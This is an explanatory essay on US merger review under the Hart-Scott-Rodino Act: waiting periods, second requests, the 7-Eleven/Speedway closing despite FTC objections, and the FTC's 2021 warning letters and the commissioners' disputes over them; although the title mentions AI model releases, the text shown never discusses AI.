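# Closing a merger at risk after the waiting period expires, and releasing an AI model while a government review is open

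## What the end of a merger waiting period settles and leaves open

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires companies planning a large merger in the United States to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ), either of which can take them to court. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, before they may close the deal, meaning complete the merger. Once the waiting period ends, they need no approval to close and may do so even while one of the agencies is still investigating them.

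The agencies enforce Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which is much older than the waiting period. As worded in the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*, it forbids an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", an agency can sue before any harm has occurred and does not have to show that prices have already risen. Section 7 applies to mergers of any size, while the HSR Act covers only larger ones, about 15 to 20 percent of American deals according to the FTC analysis cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

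For about sixty years the agencies had Section 7 but no right to advance notice, so companies could close a merger before the government reviewed it, and often did. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for fiscal 2025 describes the long litigation that followed, the harm to consumers in the meantime, and courts that often would not break up the merged company even when the government had proved its case. Supporters of a notice requirement compared breaking up a merged company to unscrambling an omelet. The 1976 Act gave the government a first look before closing but did not change the legal test.

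### From filing to closing

Suppose a manufacturer agrees in late 2026 to buy a competitor for $700 million. The price is far above the $133.9 million filing threshold that took effect in February, and under the fee table in Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026), the buyer owes $275,000. Buyer and seller each file a form with both agencies. According to the FTC's introductory guide for companies, *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2024), the form covers balance sheets, the industries and areas where the two overlap, and the planning documents in which they evaluated the deal. Each side also attests that it has signed a contract or at least a letter of intent and that it means to complete the deal, because the agencies do not want to review hypothetical mergers.

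The amount of information the form should require is in dispute. The FTC introduced a longer form in February 2025, a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, and the FTC now accepts the old form again while it appeals. The agencies think the old form requires too little information for reviewing modern mergers. The court was not persuaded, because the FTC had not identified any illegal merger in 46 years that the longer form would have stopped.

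The waiting period starts once both companies have submitted complete forms. It lasts 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. During that time the companies must run their businesses separately as well as hold off on closing. The oil companies XCL, Verdun and EP Energy agreed to pay $5.6 million because EP let the other two take over parts of its daily business before the closing. The maximum penalty in fiscal 2025 was $53,088 per day of violation.

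Meanwhile staff at both agencies read the filing to see whether the two companies compete or have some other relationship that could matter. If the deal deserves a closer look, the agencies settle between themselves which of them will take it, and until they have done so their investigators do not normally contact the companies, or anyone else, about it. Part of the 30 days can go by before the first call to a customer. (The agencies call this allocation "clearance". The word has its more common meaning below, an agency's decision that it does not object.)

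The agencies can end the wait before day 30 if the companies have asked for early termination and both agencies have finished their review and plan no action. Steven Cernak, an antitrust lawyer writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), estimated that this usually saved about ten days. The agencies suspended the practice in February 2021 and resumed it in February 2025. In fiscal 2025 they granted 265 of 911 requests, or 29 percent, compared with 73 to 81 percent historically, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). That comparison is a little unfair because the fiscal year began four months before the agencies resumed the practice.

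Or nothing happens. Day 30 passes and the companies may close. This is how most reviews end. The agencies received 3,851 filings in fiscal 2025, covering 2,006 deals, and in 1,944 of those deals they had the power to demand more information. They used it 41 times. Subtract the early terminations as well and something like 1,600 deals remain, more than four in five, for which the period simply ran out. (The counts do not rest on exactly the same base, so the figure is rough.)

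The 41 deals each received a second request, a demand for further documents and data that opens an in-depth review. The agency must issue it before the first waiting period expires. The companies then cannot close until both have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed. Complying is slow, and companies often agree to give the agency more time. Cernak writes that many of these reviews last over a year. Large deals are the most likely to receive a second request. Between $500 million and $1 billion, where the manufacturer's purchase falls, the agencies investigated 7.8 percent of deals and issued second requests in 2.2 percent. Above $10 billion, they investigated ten of nineteen deals and issued second requests in four. The total of 41 was low for recent years. Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart compare it with 59 the year before in *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights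 Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*.

A second request extends the waiting period but does not let the agency block the merger on its own. When the extended period ends, the companies can close unless a court has ordered them not to, according to the FTC's website. An agency that wants to stop a merger therefore has to persuade a federal judge. The FTC asks a district court for a preliminary injunction, which stops the companies from closing while an administrative trial within the agency decides whether the merger is lawful. The DOJ argues its whole case in the district court.

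Judges sometimes refuse the FTC's request to block a merger. In March 2025 the agency sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, and the court ruled against the agency. The FTC says its suit had already pushed the companies into selling part of a competing business. In August 2025 the agency challenged Edwards Lifesciences' $945 million purchase of JenaValve, a rival developer of heart valves. The court granted the injunction after a hearing of several days, and the companies abandoned the deal.

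### What expiry leaves open

If the manufacturer hears nothing and the 30 days run out, the HSR Act no longer prohibits closing the merger, but no official has found the merger lawful. The Act also keeps silence from counting as such a finding. Under section 18a(i)(1) in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, any action by the FTC or the DOJ in the course of the review, and any failure to act, "shall not bar any proceeding or any action with respect to such acquisition". This applies "at any time" and under any other provision of law.

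When the waiting period expires, the agency loses only its power to issue a second request and, with it, the power to delay the closing without a court order. It can still challenge the merger under Section 7. The next paragraph of the statute also preserves its ordinary powers to demand documents and testimony.

The wording covers action as well as inaction, so it also applies when the agencies terminate the waiting period early. Early termination is the nearest thing to clearance in the American system, since both agencies have looked at the deal and chosen to let it proceed. But in the notice they must publish, the agencies state only that neither "intends to take any action within such period", meaning the waiting period. A company granted early termination has better evidence of the agencies' opinion than one whose 30 days expired, although neither has any legal protection against a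 later suit.

Expiry is harder to interpret. In fiscal 2025 the agencies opened an initial investigation into 189 deals, 9.7 percent of the 1,944, and went on to a second request in 41. Roughly 150 deals were therefore investigated but never got a second request. The staff will have satisfied themselves about some of these and may have run out of time on others, but outsiders can't tell which. This is why it mattered when the FTC began, in August 2021, to send some companies letters warning that the investigation was still open. European merger law avoids the ambiguity with a standstill rule, which forbids closing until the authority has decided.

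Companies have one year after the waiting period expires to close their merger before the notification lapses, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). If the agencies granted early termination, the year runs from the day of the grant, as FTC (2019) staff confirmed to a lawyer. Companies that miss the deadline must file again and go through a new waiting period. The HSR Act sets no corresponding time limit on a government challenge. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2020) reads the Supreme Court's du Pont decision as a sign that a challenge can be viable years after closing, at least in some contexts.

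State attorneys general, customers and competitors can also challenge a merger. State attorneys general review mergers under their own laws and can sue in federal court under the Clayton Act, as the International Competition Network's *ICN Merger Notification and Procedures Template* (2021) explains. Mondaq (2024) describes private suits by customers and competitors as relatively rare. States more often join a federal suit than start their own. Four states joined the DOJ in November 2024 when it sued to block UnitedHealth's $3.3 billion purchase of Amedisys, a home health and hospice company. Collins (2026), in the Georgetown course *Merger Antitrust Law*, considers state and private challenges rare enough that almost all merger cases grow out of FTC and DOJ reviews, so those two agencies are a buyer's main concern when it weighs the risk of a later suit.

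### Notice and delay in exchange for repose

The statute alone never guarantees that a buyer can keep what it bought, but in practice buyers have been fairly sure they could. This is called repose, meaning reasonable confidence that a matter is settled and that nobody will reopen it. Many antitrust lawyers see the HSR Act as an exchange in which companies disclose their plans, hand over documents and accept a delay. In return they get repose, because the government nearly always raises any objections before the closing. Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), Cernak argued that premerger review benefits both sides, and in 2021, again for the Foundation, he described the "near certainty" that companies had come to expect from it.

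These sources have an interest in the matter. Cernak spent more than twenty years as an antitrust lawyer at General Motors, and the law firm Steptoe, which calls challenges to deals that have been through HSR review "exceedingly rare", advises companies that merge. But the FTC used to concede the point too. *What is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2002), an early edition of the FTC's guide, said that the FTC and the DOJ could still challenge mergers after closing, and that "the fact that they rarely do" had led many lawyers to find the program helpful in advising clients. The passage was still in the 2009 edition. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service, which does not advise companies, also described later challenges as rare, and added that a deal the agencies leave alone "is not immunized".

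There is good evidence that repose is a custom, but none that it is anything firmer. The Act does not mention it, and section 18a(i)(1) comes close to ruling it out. Even its defenders argue from practice. Christine Wilson, an FTC commissioner who opposed the warning letters, objected that businesses which follow the process should not be left "trapped perpetually beneath a Sword of Damocles", though she allowed for rare exceptions in the same sentence. Her objection concerns how an agency should use a power it has. Mayer Brown's *One Bite at the Apple or Two?* (2021), which was written for clients and quotes her remark, states that expiry legally removes a prohibition and is neither an approval nor a permanent clearance.

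Congress also probably did not think it was striking this bargain. Rodino expected filings for about the 150 largest mergers a year. With so few to review, companies could have inferred a good deal from a month of silence by the agencies. They can infer less when there are 2,006 filings, or 3,520 as in fiscal 2021. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argued for a longer waiting period because Congress had chosen 30 days when filings were fewer and simpler. A 2022 bill would have extended it to 120 days. But about nine in ten deals prompt no investigation, and for those, silence probably does mean that the agencies had no objection. The doubt mostly concerns the roughly 150 deals that an agency investigated and did not stop.

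Arnold & Porter cite Menesh Patel, who argues that the agencies should be more willing to challenge mergers they have already reviewed, within limits. The August 2024 edition of the FTC's guide no longer includes the line about how rarely the agencies go back to a closed merger. In that edition, the FTC warns twice that it may still bring a case after letting a deal through.

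## 7-Eleven and Speedway: closing over the agency's objection in May 2021

7-Eleven completed its $21 billion purchase of Speedway while the FTC was still investigating it, three months before the agency announced its warning letters. All four commissioners then in office said that day that they had reason to believe the deal broke the antitrust laws. The companies closed before the commissioners had agreed on what to do about it.

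### The deal and the local fuel markets

7-Eleven, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Seven & i Holdings, ran the largest convenience store chain in the United States. On August 2, 2020, it agreed to buy Speedway, the third largest, from the oil refiner Marathon Petroleum. Speedway had almost 3,900 outlets selling fuel and groceries, and Marathon was to keep supplying them with fuel for 15 years. When it announced the deal, Marathon Petroleum (2020) expected the sale to close in the first quarter of 2021.

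The FTC assessed the deal one local market at a time. Its *Complaint* describes fuel markets that extend from a few blocks to a few miles, because drivers mostly choose among stations on routes they already travel. Both chains set prices station by station, tracking what nearby competitors charged. Where a Speedway stood close to a 7-Eleven, competition between them held down prices at both. Once 7-Eleven owned both stations, it could raise the price at one knowing that some of the drivers it lost would fill up at the other. The FTC also worried that the few remaining competitors would follow each other's price increases instead of undercutting them, which is easy to do because stations post their prices on signs visible from the street.

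The agency counted 293 local markets, in 20 states, where the merger would leave three or fewer independent competitors.

| Competitors before and after the merger | Gasoline markets | Diesel markets |
|---|---|---|
| From two to one | 31 | 26 |
| From three to two | 73 | 63 |
| From four to three | 160 | 64 |
| Total | 264 | 153 |

The totals add up to more than 293 because the FTC had concerns about both fuels in 124 of the markets. No court tested these figures, though 7-Eleven eventually agreed to sell a station in each of the 293 markets.

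### Four extensions and a settlement without a majority

The FTC issued a second request, which extended the waiting period. Companies in this position often also sign a timing agreement, promising the agency's staff not to close before a certain date. The public chronology comes from 7-Eleven's *7‑Eleven, Inc. Response to FTC Commissioner Statement* (2021). The company said it could have pushed the Commission to vote as early as January 2021. Instead it changed its timing agreement on February 2, February 19, March 22 and April 9, each time at the staff's request, and in the last version it made clear that it planned to close on May 14.

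FTC documents confirm the closing date, but the dates of the four extensions come only from the company. The commissioners had strong reason to correct those dates if they were wrong, and six weeks later two commissioners pointed out that nobody had done so.

7-Eleven and the staff used the time to work out which stations it would have to sell and who could buy them. At the end of April they signed a settlement covering 293 outlets. 7-Eleven understood that the staff, including leaders of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, had recommended the settlement to the commissioners. Convenience Store News (2021) reported that Marathon's chief executive, Michael Hennigan, told investors on May 4 that the closing was "weeks, not months" away.

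But FTC staff can only propose a settlement, which a majority of the commissioners must accept. In May 2021 there were four commissioners instead of the usual five, because the Republican chairman, Joseph Simons, had left after the change of administration. The four were two Democrats, acting chairwoman Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Rohit Chopra, and two Republicans, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson.

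On May 11, three days before the planned closing, Slaughter and Chopra asked for more time. According to 7-Eleven, their only objection was that the settlement gave it too long to sell the stations. The company found this ironic because the staff had proposed the long period to help the buyers, and 7-Eleven had offered several times to shorten it. 7-Eleven refused a fifth extension, the timing agreement lapsed overnight, and the companies closed the deal on the morning of May 14.

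### The commissioners blame the companies and each other

Slaughter and Chopra responded the same day in a statement that the FTC published. They said they had "reason to believe that this transaction is illegal" and that in many local markets it created a monopoly or reduced the number of competitors from three to two. They called the decision to close "highly unusual" and wrote, "The parties have closed their transaction at their own risk." They said the investigation would continue and that they would keep working with state attorneys general.

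Phillips and Wilson (2021), in *Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson*, agreed that hundreds of the overlaps probably violated the law and blamed their colleagues for the result. The companies had announced the deal nine months earlier, and the staff had worked under Slaughter's direction since late January. Phillips and Wilson thought the Commission should have ordered divestitures or sued. Instead, they argued, it had produced "a strongly worded statement" that bound nobody and left consumers "completely unprotected". They had seen nothing to suggest that the companies had acted in bad faith. In *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, issued that August, Wilson (2021) accused the Commission of having "flouted a negotiated timing agreement".

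7-Eleven replied that it was legally allowed to close and was already following the terms of the April settlement. The Commission had not accepted that settlement, so consumers had only the company's assurance that it would follow the terms. On May 19, 7-Eleven announced that it had signed contracts to sell the 293 stores.

Antitrust lawyers interviewed for *7-Eleven Deal Catches FTC Divided And Off Guard* (Koenig, 2021) were puzzled that four commissioners who all objected to the merger could not agree on a response. Joel Mitnick, a former FTC trial attorney, compared the agency's surprise to that of the police captain in *Casablanca* who is shocked to find gambling in the café where he collects his winnings. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, wrote to Slaughter that the deadlock "raises issues of basic competence".

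Phillips and Wilson have the stronger argument on timing. If 7-Eleven's chronology is right, the FTC had known the closing date for five weeks. Slaughter and Chopra responded in June that companies proposing a merger of this size, with obvious legal problems, must accept that a proper review may take time. That is a fair reason to ask for another extension, but it did not oblige 7-Eleven to grant one.

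### Why the companies could close

The two sides were publicly arguing about different laws. Slaughter and Chopra called the transaction illegal mainly because they believed it violated Section 7, while 7-Eleven insisted that it was allowed to close because no waiting period or court order prevented it. They could both be right, since a merger that complies with the HSR Act can still violate Section 7.

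The statutory waiting period had already expired. The FTC has explained that a timing agreement does not extend that period and that any further delay is a matter of contract. The timing agreement had also expired by the morning of May 14. The purchase agreement between 7-Eleven and Marathon did not require the FTC's approval. Its conditions, quoted in the law firm Cadwalader's analysis *7-Eleven/Speedway* (2021), were that the HSR waiting period had ended and that no law or order prohibited the sale.

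The Commission had two ways to prevent the closing, and each needed a majority. It could accept the settlement, which would have made the sale of the stations binding before Speedway changed hands. Or it could ask a court for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. The FTC's 2018 model timing agreement is designed to make the second option easier. Companies that sign it promise 30 days' notice before closing and consent in advance to a restraining order that blocks the deal until after the fifth business day following the judge's ruling on the injunction. If 7-Eleven's agreement followed the model, the FTC could probably have delayed the closing for weeks by filing suit before the agreement lapsed.

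The suit would not have been easy to win. Stephen Calkins, a former FTC general counsel, told Koenig that the companies would have had a good chance of persuading a judge to consider the merger with the 293 sales included. The FTC would then have had to argue that a remedy negotiated by its own staff was inadequate. The same four commissioners did agree on another merger six days after the closing, voting unanimously on May 20 to challenge a merger of cement producers in Pennsylvania. The Justice Department cannot deadlock as the FTC did over Speedway, because a single official there makes the decision.

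It is less clear whether 7-Eleven could have waited. *Crossing the Finish Line*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the purchase agreement called for closing on the third business day after the parties had met all the conditions, so 7-Eleven may have owed it to Marathon to close. Cadwalader treats the closing as 7-Eleven's choice, because the contract gave 7-Eleven control of the antitrust strategy. The two readings are compatible. The parties could have agreed to wait, but Marathon was about to receive $21 billion and had little reason to agree.

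### The consent order

On June 25, 2021, six weeks after the closing, the FTC issued its complaint and accepted a revised settlement. The vote was 4–0. Lina Khan, who had become chair in the meantime, did not participate. 7-Eleven had to sell 124 outlets to Anabi Oil, 106 to CrossAmerica Partners and 63 to Jacksons Food Stores, for a total of 293, the same number as in April.

The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Orders to Aid Public Comment* (2021) explains the change from the first proposal only by saying that a majority had found "certain provisions" of it insufficient. *Joint Concurring Statement of Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2021) points to two features of the new proposal. The first was the schedule. 7-Eleven had 180 days from May 14 to sell everything, and had to transfer at least 20 percent of each buyer's stations by day 90, another 20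 percent by day 120 and another 20 percent by day 150. The buyers controlled the dates for individual stations. The second feature was a ban on enforcing noncompete clauses against franchisees or workers who might want jobs at the stations being sold.

The order also required a separate team to set fuel prices at each station until its sale went through, and an outside monitor checked that 7-Eleven complied. The company paid no fine, but for five years it needed the FTC's approval to buy back any of the outlets, and for ten years it had to notify the agency before buying certain competing stations nearby.

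Chopra and Slaughter presented this as a vindication, writing that 7-Eleven had learned that the Commission "will not be dared into accepting settlements we do not find adequate". Phillips and Wilson replied in a second joint statement that the number of outlets had not changed and that the noncompete term was narrow and resembled those in earlier orders. The interim deadlines were an improvement, since without them 7-Eleven could have left most of the sales to the end. But 7-Eleven said it had already offered to sell faster, so the Commission might have obtained much the same schedule before May 14.

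The FTC also alleged that 7-Eleven had closed the acquisition "with full knowledge" that it was illegal. This is a strong accusation against a company that had signed a remedy with the agency's staff. Phillips and Wilson voted for the complaint, but they referred the public to 7-Eleven's account and noted that no commissioner had disputed its truth.

The order became final on November 10, 2021, 180 days after the closing. The number of stations to be divested had fallen to 292 by then. The FTC (2021) removed one of the Jacksons stations because one of the companies' outlets in that market was going out of business anyway. In January 2023 the agency amended the order at 7-Eleven's request to correct 23 clerical errors in the list of stations that required prior notice.

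### The later suit concerned an older order

In December 2023, the FTC sued 7-Eleven for violating a 2018 consent order from an earlier deal, its $3.3 billion purchase of about 1,100 fuel outlets from Sunoco. The FTC mentions the suit on its web page for the Speedway case, *In the Matter of Seven & i Holdings Co., Ltd*. The 2018 order required 7-Eleven to notify the FTC before acquiring any station on a specified list. The FTC alleged that 7-Eleven acquired one of them, in St. Petersburg, Florida, in December 2018, did not report it until March 2022, and filed eight false compliance reports in the meantime (*Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief*, 2023).

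The maximum penalty was over $77 million. In December 2025 7-Eleven settled for $4.5 million, about 6 percent of that, which the FTC called the largest penalty it had ever collected for a prior-notice violation. 7-Eleven had already sold the station at the agency's urging. The suit did not allege any breach of the Speedway order. It mentioned Speedway as background, as one of two large acquisitions that the FTC had found unlawful, and the agency cited this history to argue for a penalty that would deter a "serial acquirer". The FTC could have made the same argument if 7-Eleven had waited for the Speedway settlement before closing.

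### What closing early gained and cost

Marathon gained the most, because it had its money and no longer had to worry that the deal would fall through. The sale brought in an estimated $16.5 billion after tax, according to WKXA's *Marathon’s Sale Of Speedway To 7-Eleven Closes*, and the company expected to spend $10 billion buying back its own shares.

7-Eleven got Speedway at least six weeks sooner than it would have by waiting for the June vote. Cadwalader suggested that the company might have chosen to close before the Senate decided on Khan's nomination, because her confirmation would give the Democrats a third vote on the Commission. Khan then took no part in the case, but 7-Eleven could not have counted on that in May.

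The main risk was that the FTC would demand more divestitures. Freshfields pointed out that the purchase agreement capped them and that 7-Eleven, having closed, might now have to sell more than it had agreed to. It did not have to. The documented drawbacks were the interim deadlines, the noncompete term, a formal accusation of knowingly breaking the law and six weeks of uncertainty. During those weeks, Seven & i postponed the presentation of its medium-term business plan, which it rescheduled for July 1, according to NACS's *7-Eleven Wins FTC OK for Consent Order in Speedway Deal* (2021).

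From May 14 to June 25, 7-Eleven owned competing stations in all 293 markets, and no order required it to sell them or price them separately. Even after that, it could hold up to 40 percent of them until the last month of the schedule. It is therefore hard to accept Chopra and Slaughter's claim that the extra weeks ensured that the companies, and not consumers, would bear any risk. The FTC alleged that the merger made higher prices likely, but it did not allege that prices had risen.

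7-Eleven took less risk than the phrase "at their own risk" suggests. Before closing the deal, it knew which stations the agency's staff wanted it to sell, and it had buyers for them. It could also sell a few hundred gas stations without breaking up the rest of the business. A company whose initial 30-day waiting period expires during an investigation usually doesn't know which assets the agency would want it to sell, and may not know what the agency objects to.

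## The FTC's warning letters of August 2021

On August 3, 2021, less than three months after 7-Eleven closed on Speedway, the FTC announced that it had begun sending a standard letter to some companies whose waiting period was about to run out while its staff were still investigating them. It warned them that if they closed, they would do so "at their own risk". Slaughter and Chopra had used the same phrase about 7-Eleven, but they believed that the Speedway merger was illegal, whereas the FTC had not finished assessing the mergers covered by these letters.

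Holly Vedova, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, which investigates mergers, explained the letters in a blog post. Jenkins (2021) reprints the main passage in *HSR Filings*. Vedova blamed "a tidal wave of merger filings" and thought it important to be "upfront about these capacity constraints". She also cautioned companies not to infer that a deal was unlawful because they had received a letter, or lawful because they had not.

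### More filings and no early termination

Merger filings had in fact surged. The FTC received 343 notifications in July 2021, compared with 112 in July 2020, according to Reuters' *U.S. antitrust enforcer says merger wave means slower vetting* (2021). That comparison exaggerates the trend, because July 2020 was in the first summer of the pandemic. But WilmerHale's *The FTC's New "Warning Letter" in Merger Reviews* (2021) reports that the agencies had processed over 2,400 deals in the first nine months of the fiscal year, already more than in any full year since 2000. A week before the announcement, Khan told a House hearing that the volume was "significantly straining commission resources", according to Bloomberg News' *FTC's Khan Says Merger Wave Is Straining Agency Resources* (2021). In a second blog post, on September 28, the FTC said it had roughly two-thirds as many employees as forty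 years earlier.

The agencies had already suspended early termination in February, citing the number of filings and a "challenging transition period" between administrations, according to Covington's *Early Termination of HSR Waiting Periods Temporarily Suspended* (2021). Slaughter defended the decision by noting that the law gives the agencies 30 days (quoted in Competition Policy International's *FTC, DOJ Temporarily Suspend Practice of Early Terminations*).

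The suspension made the agencies' silence harder to interpret. Until February, a company with a harmless deal could ask for early termination and learn that both agencies had finished reviewing it. After that, nothing happened on day 30 whether a deal was harmless or staff had run out of time to investigate it. The letters identified some of the unfinished investigations, but Vedova's caution meant that not receiving a letter gave companies little reassurance.

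### The letter, sentence by sentence

The FTC's sample letter, addressed to a fictional lawyer named Jane Doe, has eight sentences. White & Case's *Federal Trade Commission's Pre-Consummation Warning Letters Signal New Risk of Closing* (2021) reproduces it in full.

The FTC begins the letter with "As you know" and reminds Doe that the Bureau of Competition has been investigating whether her client's deal may violate Section 7 or Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which covers unfair methods of competition. The recipient is therefore a company already under investigation. The FTC then states that the waiting period "will expire imminently" but that the investigation "remains open and ongoing". Investigations could legally continue after expiry even before August 2021, since the U.S. Code leaves the agencies' investigative powers intact. But the company learned from the letter that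 the investigation of its own deal was still open, which the FTC would not normally have volunteered.

In the third sentence, the FTC warned that the companies would close at their own risk. The warning created no new risk, and it implies that the companies were free to close. In the fourth, the FTC said that inaction before expiry "should not be construed as a determination regarding the lawfulness of the transaction", which restates section 18a(i)(1).

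The fifth sentence is misleading because it suggests that a completed investigation would settle whether the merger is lawful. The FTC writes that "no such determination could be made" until it completes its investigation. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Now Sending Warning Letters When It Does Not Finish Merger Reviews* (2021) quotes Vedova acknowledging that the agency can challenge a deal "regardless of whether it was initially investigated". A company that delayed its closing until the staff had finished would know more about their views but would have no legal protection.

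Next the FTC warns that the companies "cannot stop the investigation or avoid an enforcement action by consummating". This too was old law, although the agencies had rarely acted on it. White & Case cite a survey that found 51 government challenges to closed mergers in three decades, brought from three days to eight years after closing. The companies had been required to notify the merger in six cases and not in 23, and the requirement is unspecified for the other 22. Even if notification was required in all 22, the total would be 28 cases, or less than one a year.

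Only the seventh sentence has new language. In it the FTC mentions its "commitment to aggressive enforcement" and says it may challenge mergers that "threaten to reduce competition and harm consumers, workers, and honest businesses". Mayer Brown took the mention of workers and honest businesses as a hint that the agency was considering new theories of harm. White & Case wondered whether "honest businesses" meant small and medium-sized companies, which would be closer to European practice. But a form letter can't amend Section 7, and under the FTC's wording a merger still has to threaten competition.

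At the end of the letter, the FTC reserves the right to take "any and all available legal actions" and seek "any and all appropriate remedies". Its press release said more bluntly that it might "seek to undo the transaction", which it already had the power to do. Delay might weaken that power, because a federal judge had noted in June 2021 that laches, a doctrine that penalizes plaintiffs for waiting too long, could apply to challenges to old mergers. The letters may have slightly strengthened the FTC's position in any later suit, because a company that had received one would find it harder to complain of surprise.

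Lawyers who advise merging companies mostly disliked the letters but agreed that the law had not changed. Mayer Brown reached that conclusion about the letters, and Steptoe's *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty into the HSR Review Process* (2021) makes the same point about Vedova's post. Steptoe worried about the prospect of investigations with no time limit, which ran against almost fifty years of practice. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Warning Reminds Parties* (2021) read the announcement as a sign that the FTC would have to rely more on reviewing mergers after they closed.

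### Why the FTC did not issue second requests instead

The FTC used the letter for deals that it had investigated without issuing a second request but felt it had not had enough time to review, according to the National Law Review (2021). A second request would have kept these deals legally on hold.

| | Second request | Warning letter |
|---|---|---|
| Can the companies close? | Not until both have substantially complied and, usually, another 30 days have passed | Yes, as soon as the waiting period ends |
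| What must they hand over? | The documents and data the agency asks for | Nothing, unless the agency makes a separate demand |
| How long does the agency have? | Usually 30 days after the companies comply, unless a court grants more | No limit |
| Can they object? | Yes, by petition to a senior official who is not responsible for the case | The HSR Act provides no procedure |

The shortage of staff explains better than the shortage of time why the FTC sent letters instead of second requests. The FTC did not need evidence of harm to issue a second request, as long as it did so before the first waiting period ended. But after a second request, staff negotiate with the companies over which files to search, sometimes at length, and then have to read what arrives. The companies must assemble what WilmerHale calls a "typically enormous" quantity of documents and data, so some with a mildly doubtful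 deal may well have preferred a letter.

A company can also give the agency more time without a second request through an established practice called "pull and refile". The company withdraws its notification and submits it again, which starts another 30 days. But the agency cannot make it do this. Khan and her fellow Democratic commissioners later objected to relying on the companies' cooperation. In a passage quoted by CFO Dive, they wrote that the agency should not need "permission from merging parties" before it can take as long as its legal duties demand.

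The FTC could send a letter without permission and with almost no work. But the letter did not reduce the work of the investigation, and if the companies closed the merger, the staff would have to finish investigating while the two businesses were being combined. According to WilmerHale, the companies had to choose between closing with the investigation still open and waiting for an agency that no longer had a deadline. A company that complies with a second request at least knows that the agency must eventually sue or let it close.

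### Wilson's objection

Commissioner Wilson responded on August 9 with *Regarding the Announcement of Pre-Consummation Warning Letters* (Wilson, 2021), which argued that the HSR Act was a compromise and that the FTC was reneging on it. Before 1976, companies could merge when they liked, but a later government suit could waste the effort they had put into negotiating the deal and combining their businesses. Under the Act, they gave up their unqualified right to merge and accepted a review that, in a difficult case, can require several terabytes of documents and millions of dollars.

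Wilson wrote that they got repose in return. She pointed out that many companies tell the agencies about deals that the Act does not require them to report, because they want the same assurance. She argued that the Act would lose its meaning if the FTC left investigations without an end date "as a matter of routine" whenever filings surged.

Wilson also saw the letters as part of a pattern in which the FTC had suspended early termination in February, mishandled Speedway in May, and in July withdrawn a 1995 policy on requiring companies to notify it of later mergers or get its approval for them. She thought the HSR system was "suffering death by a thousand cuts". Joshua Wright, a former commissioner, had already written on Twitter, "RIP: HSR era of merger review. 1976-2021." Wilson concluded that if the FTC's majority wanted a different system or more staff, it should ask Congress and not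 resort to "self-help".

The statute does not support Wilson's strongest claim, that the letters defied the will of Congress. Section 18a(i)(1) allows later challenges, and Congress set no end date for investigations. Wilson accepted that the agencies may challenge a merger after HSR review. Congress did restrict how long an agency can hold up a closing. Only a court can extend the final 30 days after a second request, and in 2000 Congress told both agencies to reform their reviews to eliminate "undue delay". But those limits apply to legal bars on closing, and a company with a warning letter could close on day 31. Her argument is better as a criticism of policy, because companies were going through the same procedure at the same cost and some were getting less assurance.

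The FTC argued that lacking the staff to finish reviewing a merger should not count as approving it. That is right on the law, because the statute covers "any failure" to act, whatever the reason. The argument is less persuasive as a reason for leaving companies in doubt indefinitely. Companies do not control the FTC's budget, and the agency could lawfully have extended the waiting period for any deal that worried it enough.

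### Was the workload really unprecedented?

Wilson doubted that the volume of filings explained the backlog. Companies had reported an average of 273 deals a month over the previous twelve months. From 1996 to 2000 the average was 359, almost a third higher, and the agencies did not routinely send warning letters then. Even the 343 notifications in July 2021 were below the earlier average.

The two periods are not quite comparable. Congress raised the filing threshold in 2000, and by 2021 companies generally had to report only deals worth more than $92 million. Many deals in the older average would have been too small to count in 2021, and small deals are usually easier to review. The FTC gave another reason in its September post: the amount of electronic material in investigations and lawsuits had grown "exponentially" since the 1990s. Most of that burden comes from second requests and litigation,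 which the deals in question had avoided, but it left the staff handling it with less time for new filings.

The FTC's figure for its shrinking workforce does not rebut Wilson's argument, because it compares 2021 with about 1981, not the late 1990s. The useful comparison would be the number of people reviewing mergers in 1996–2000 against the number in 2021, but neither Wilson's statement nor the September post includes that comparison.

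Wilson also noted that the Justice Department, which receives the same filings, did not appear to have trouble finishing its reviews on time. She gave no figures, and the department had supported suspending early termination in February, partly because of the volume of filings. She suspected that the FTC was slow because it was preparing to treat more mergers as suspect. Some reformers wanted to return to guidelines from 1968, under which the government might challenge a merger between two companies that each had 5 percent of a market. Between 2010 and 2019, the agencies had issued second requests in 2.2 to 3.9 percent of notified deals each year. She argued that a logjam was certain if 10 or 15 percent became suspect.

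This was speculation in August, but the FTC's September post gave it some support. The agency announced that it would make its reviews "more comprehensive" and might examine a merger's effects on workers and the role of investment firms. Whatever their merits, these changes meant more work on each deal at a time when the agency said it could not keep up, so the FTC's own choices caused some of the pressure on its staff.

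### The charge that the letters would deter lawful mergers

Noah Phillips, the other Republican commissioner, was more concerned with the letters' purpose. MLex's *FTC's Phillips concerned 'warning letters' are intended to 'chill legal M&A'* (2021) reports that, in his experience, the FTC had previously sent similar letters only in extreme cases, when companies threatened to close a problematic merger while a review was finding signs of illegality. He told Reuters that the government should not threaten litigation "without a belief the law has been or will be broken". If the FTC was sending letters without any reason to think a deal illegal, he feared that they were "intended to chill legal M&A across the board".

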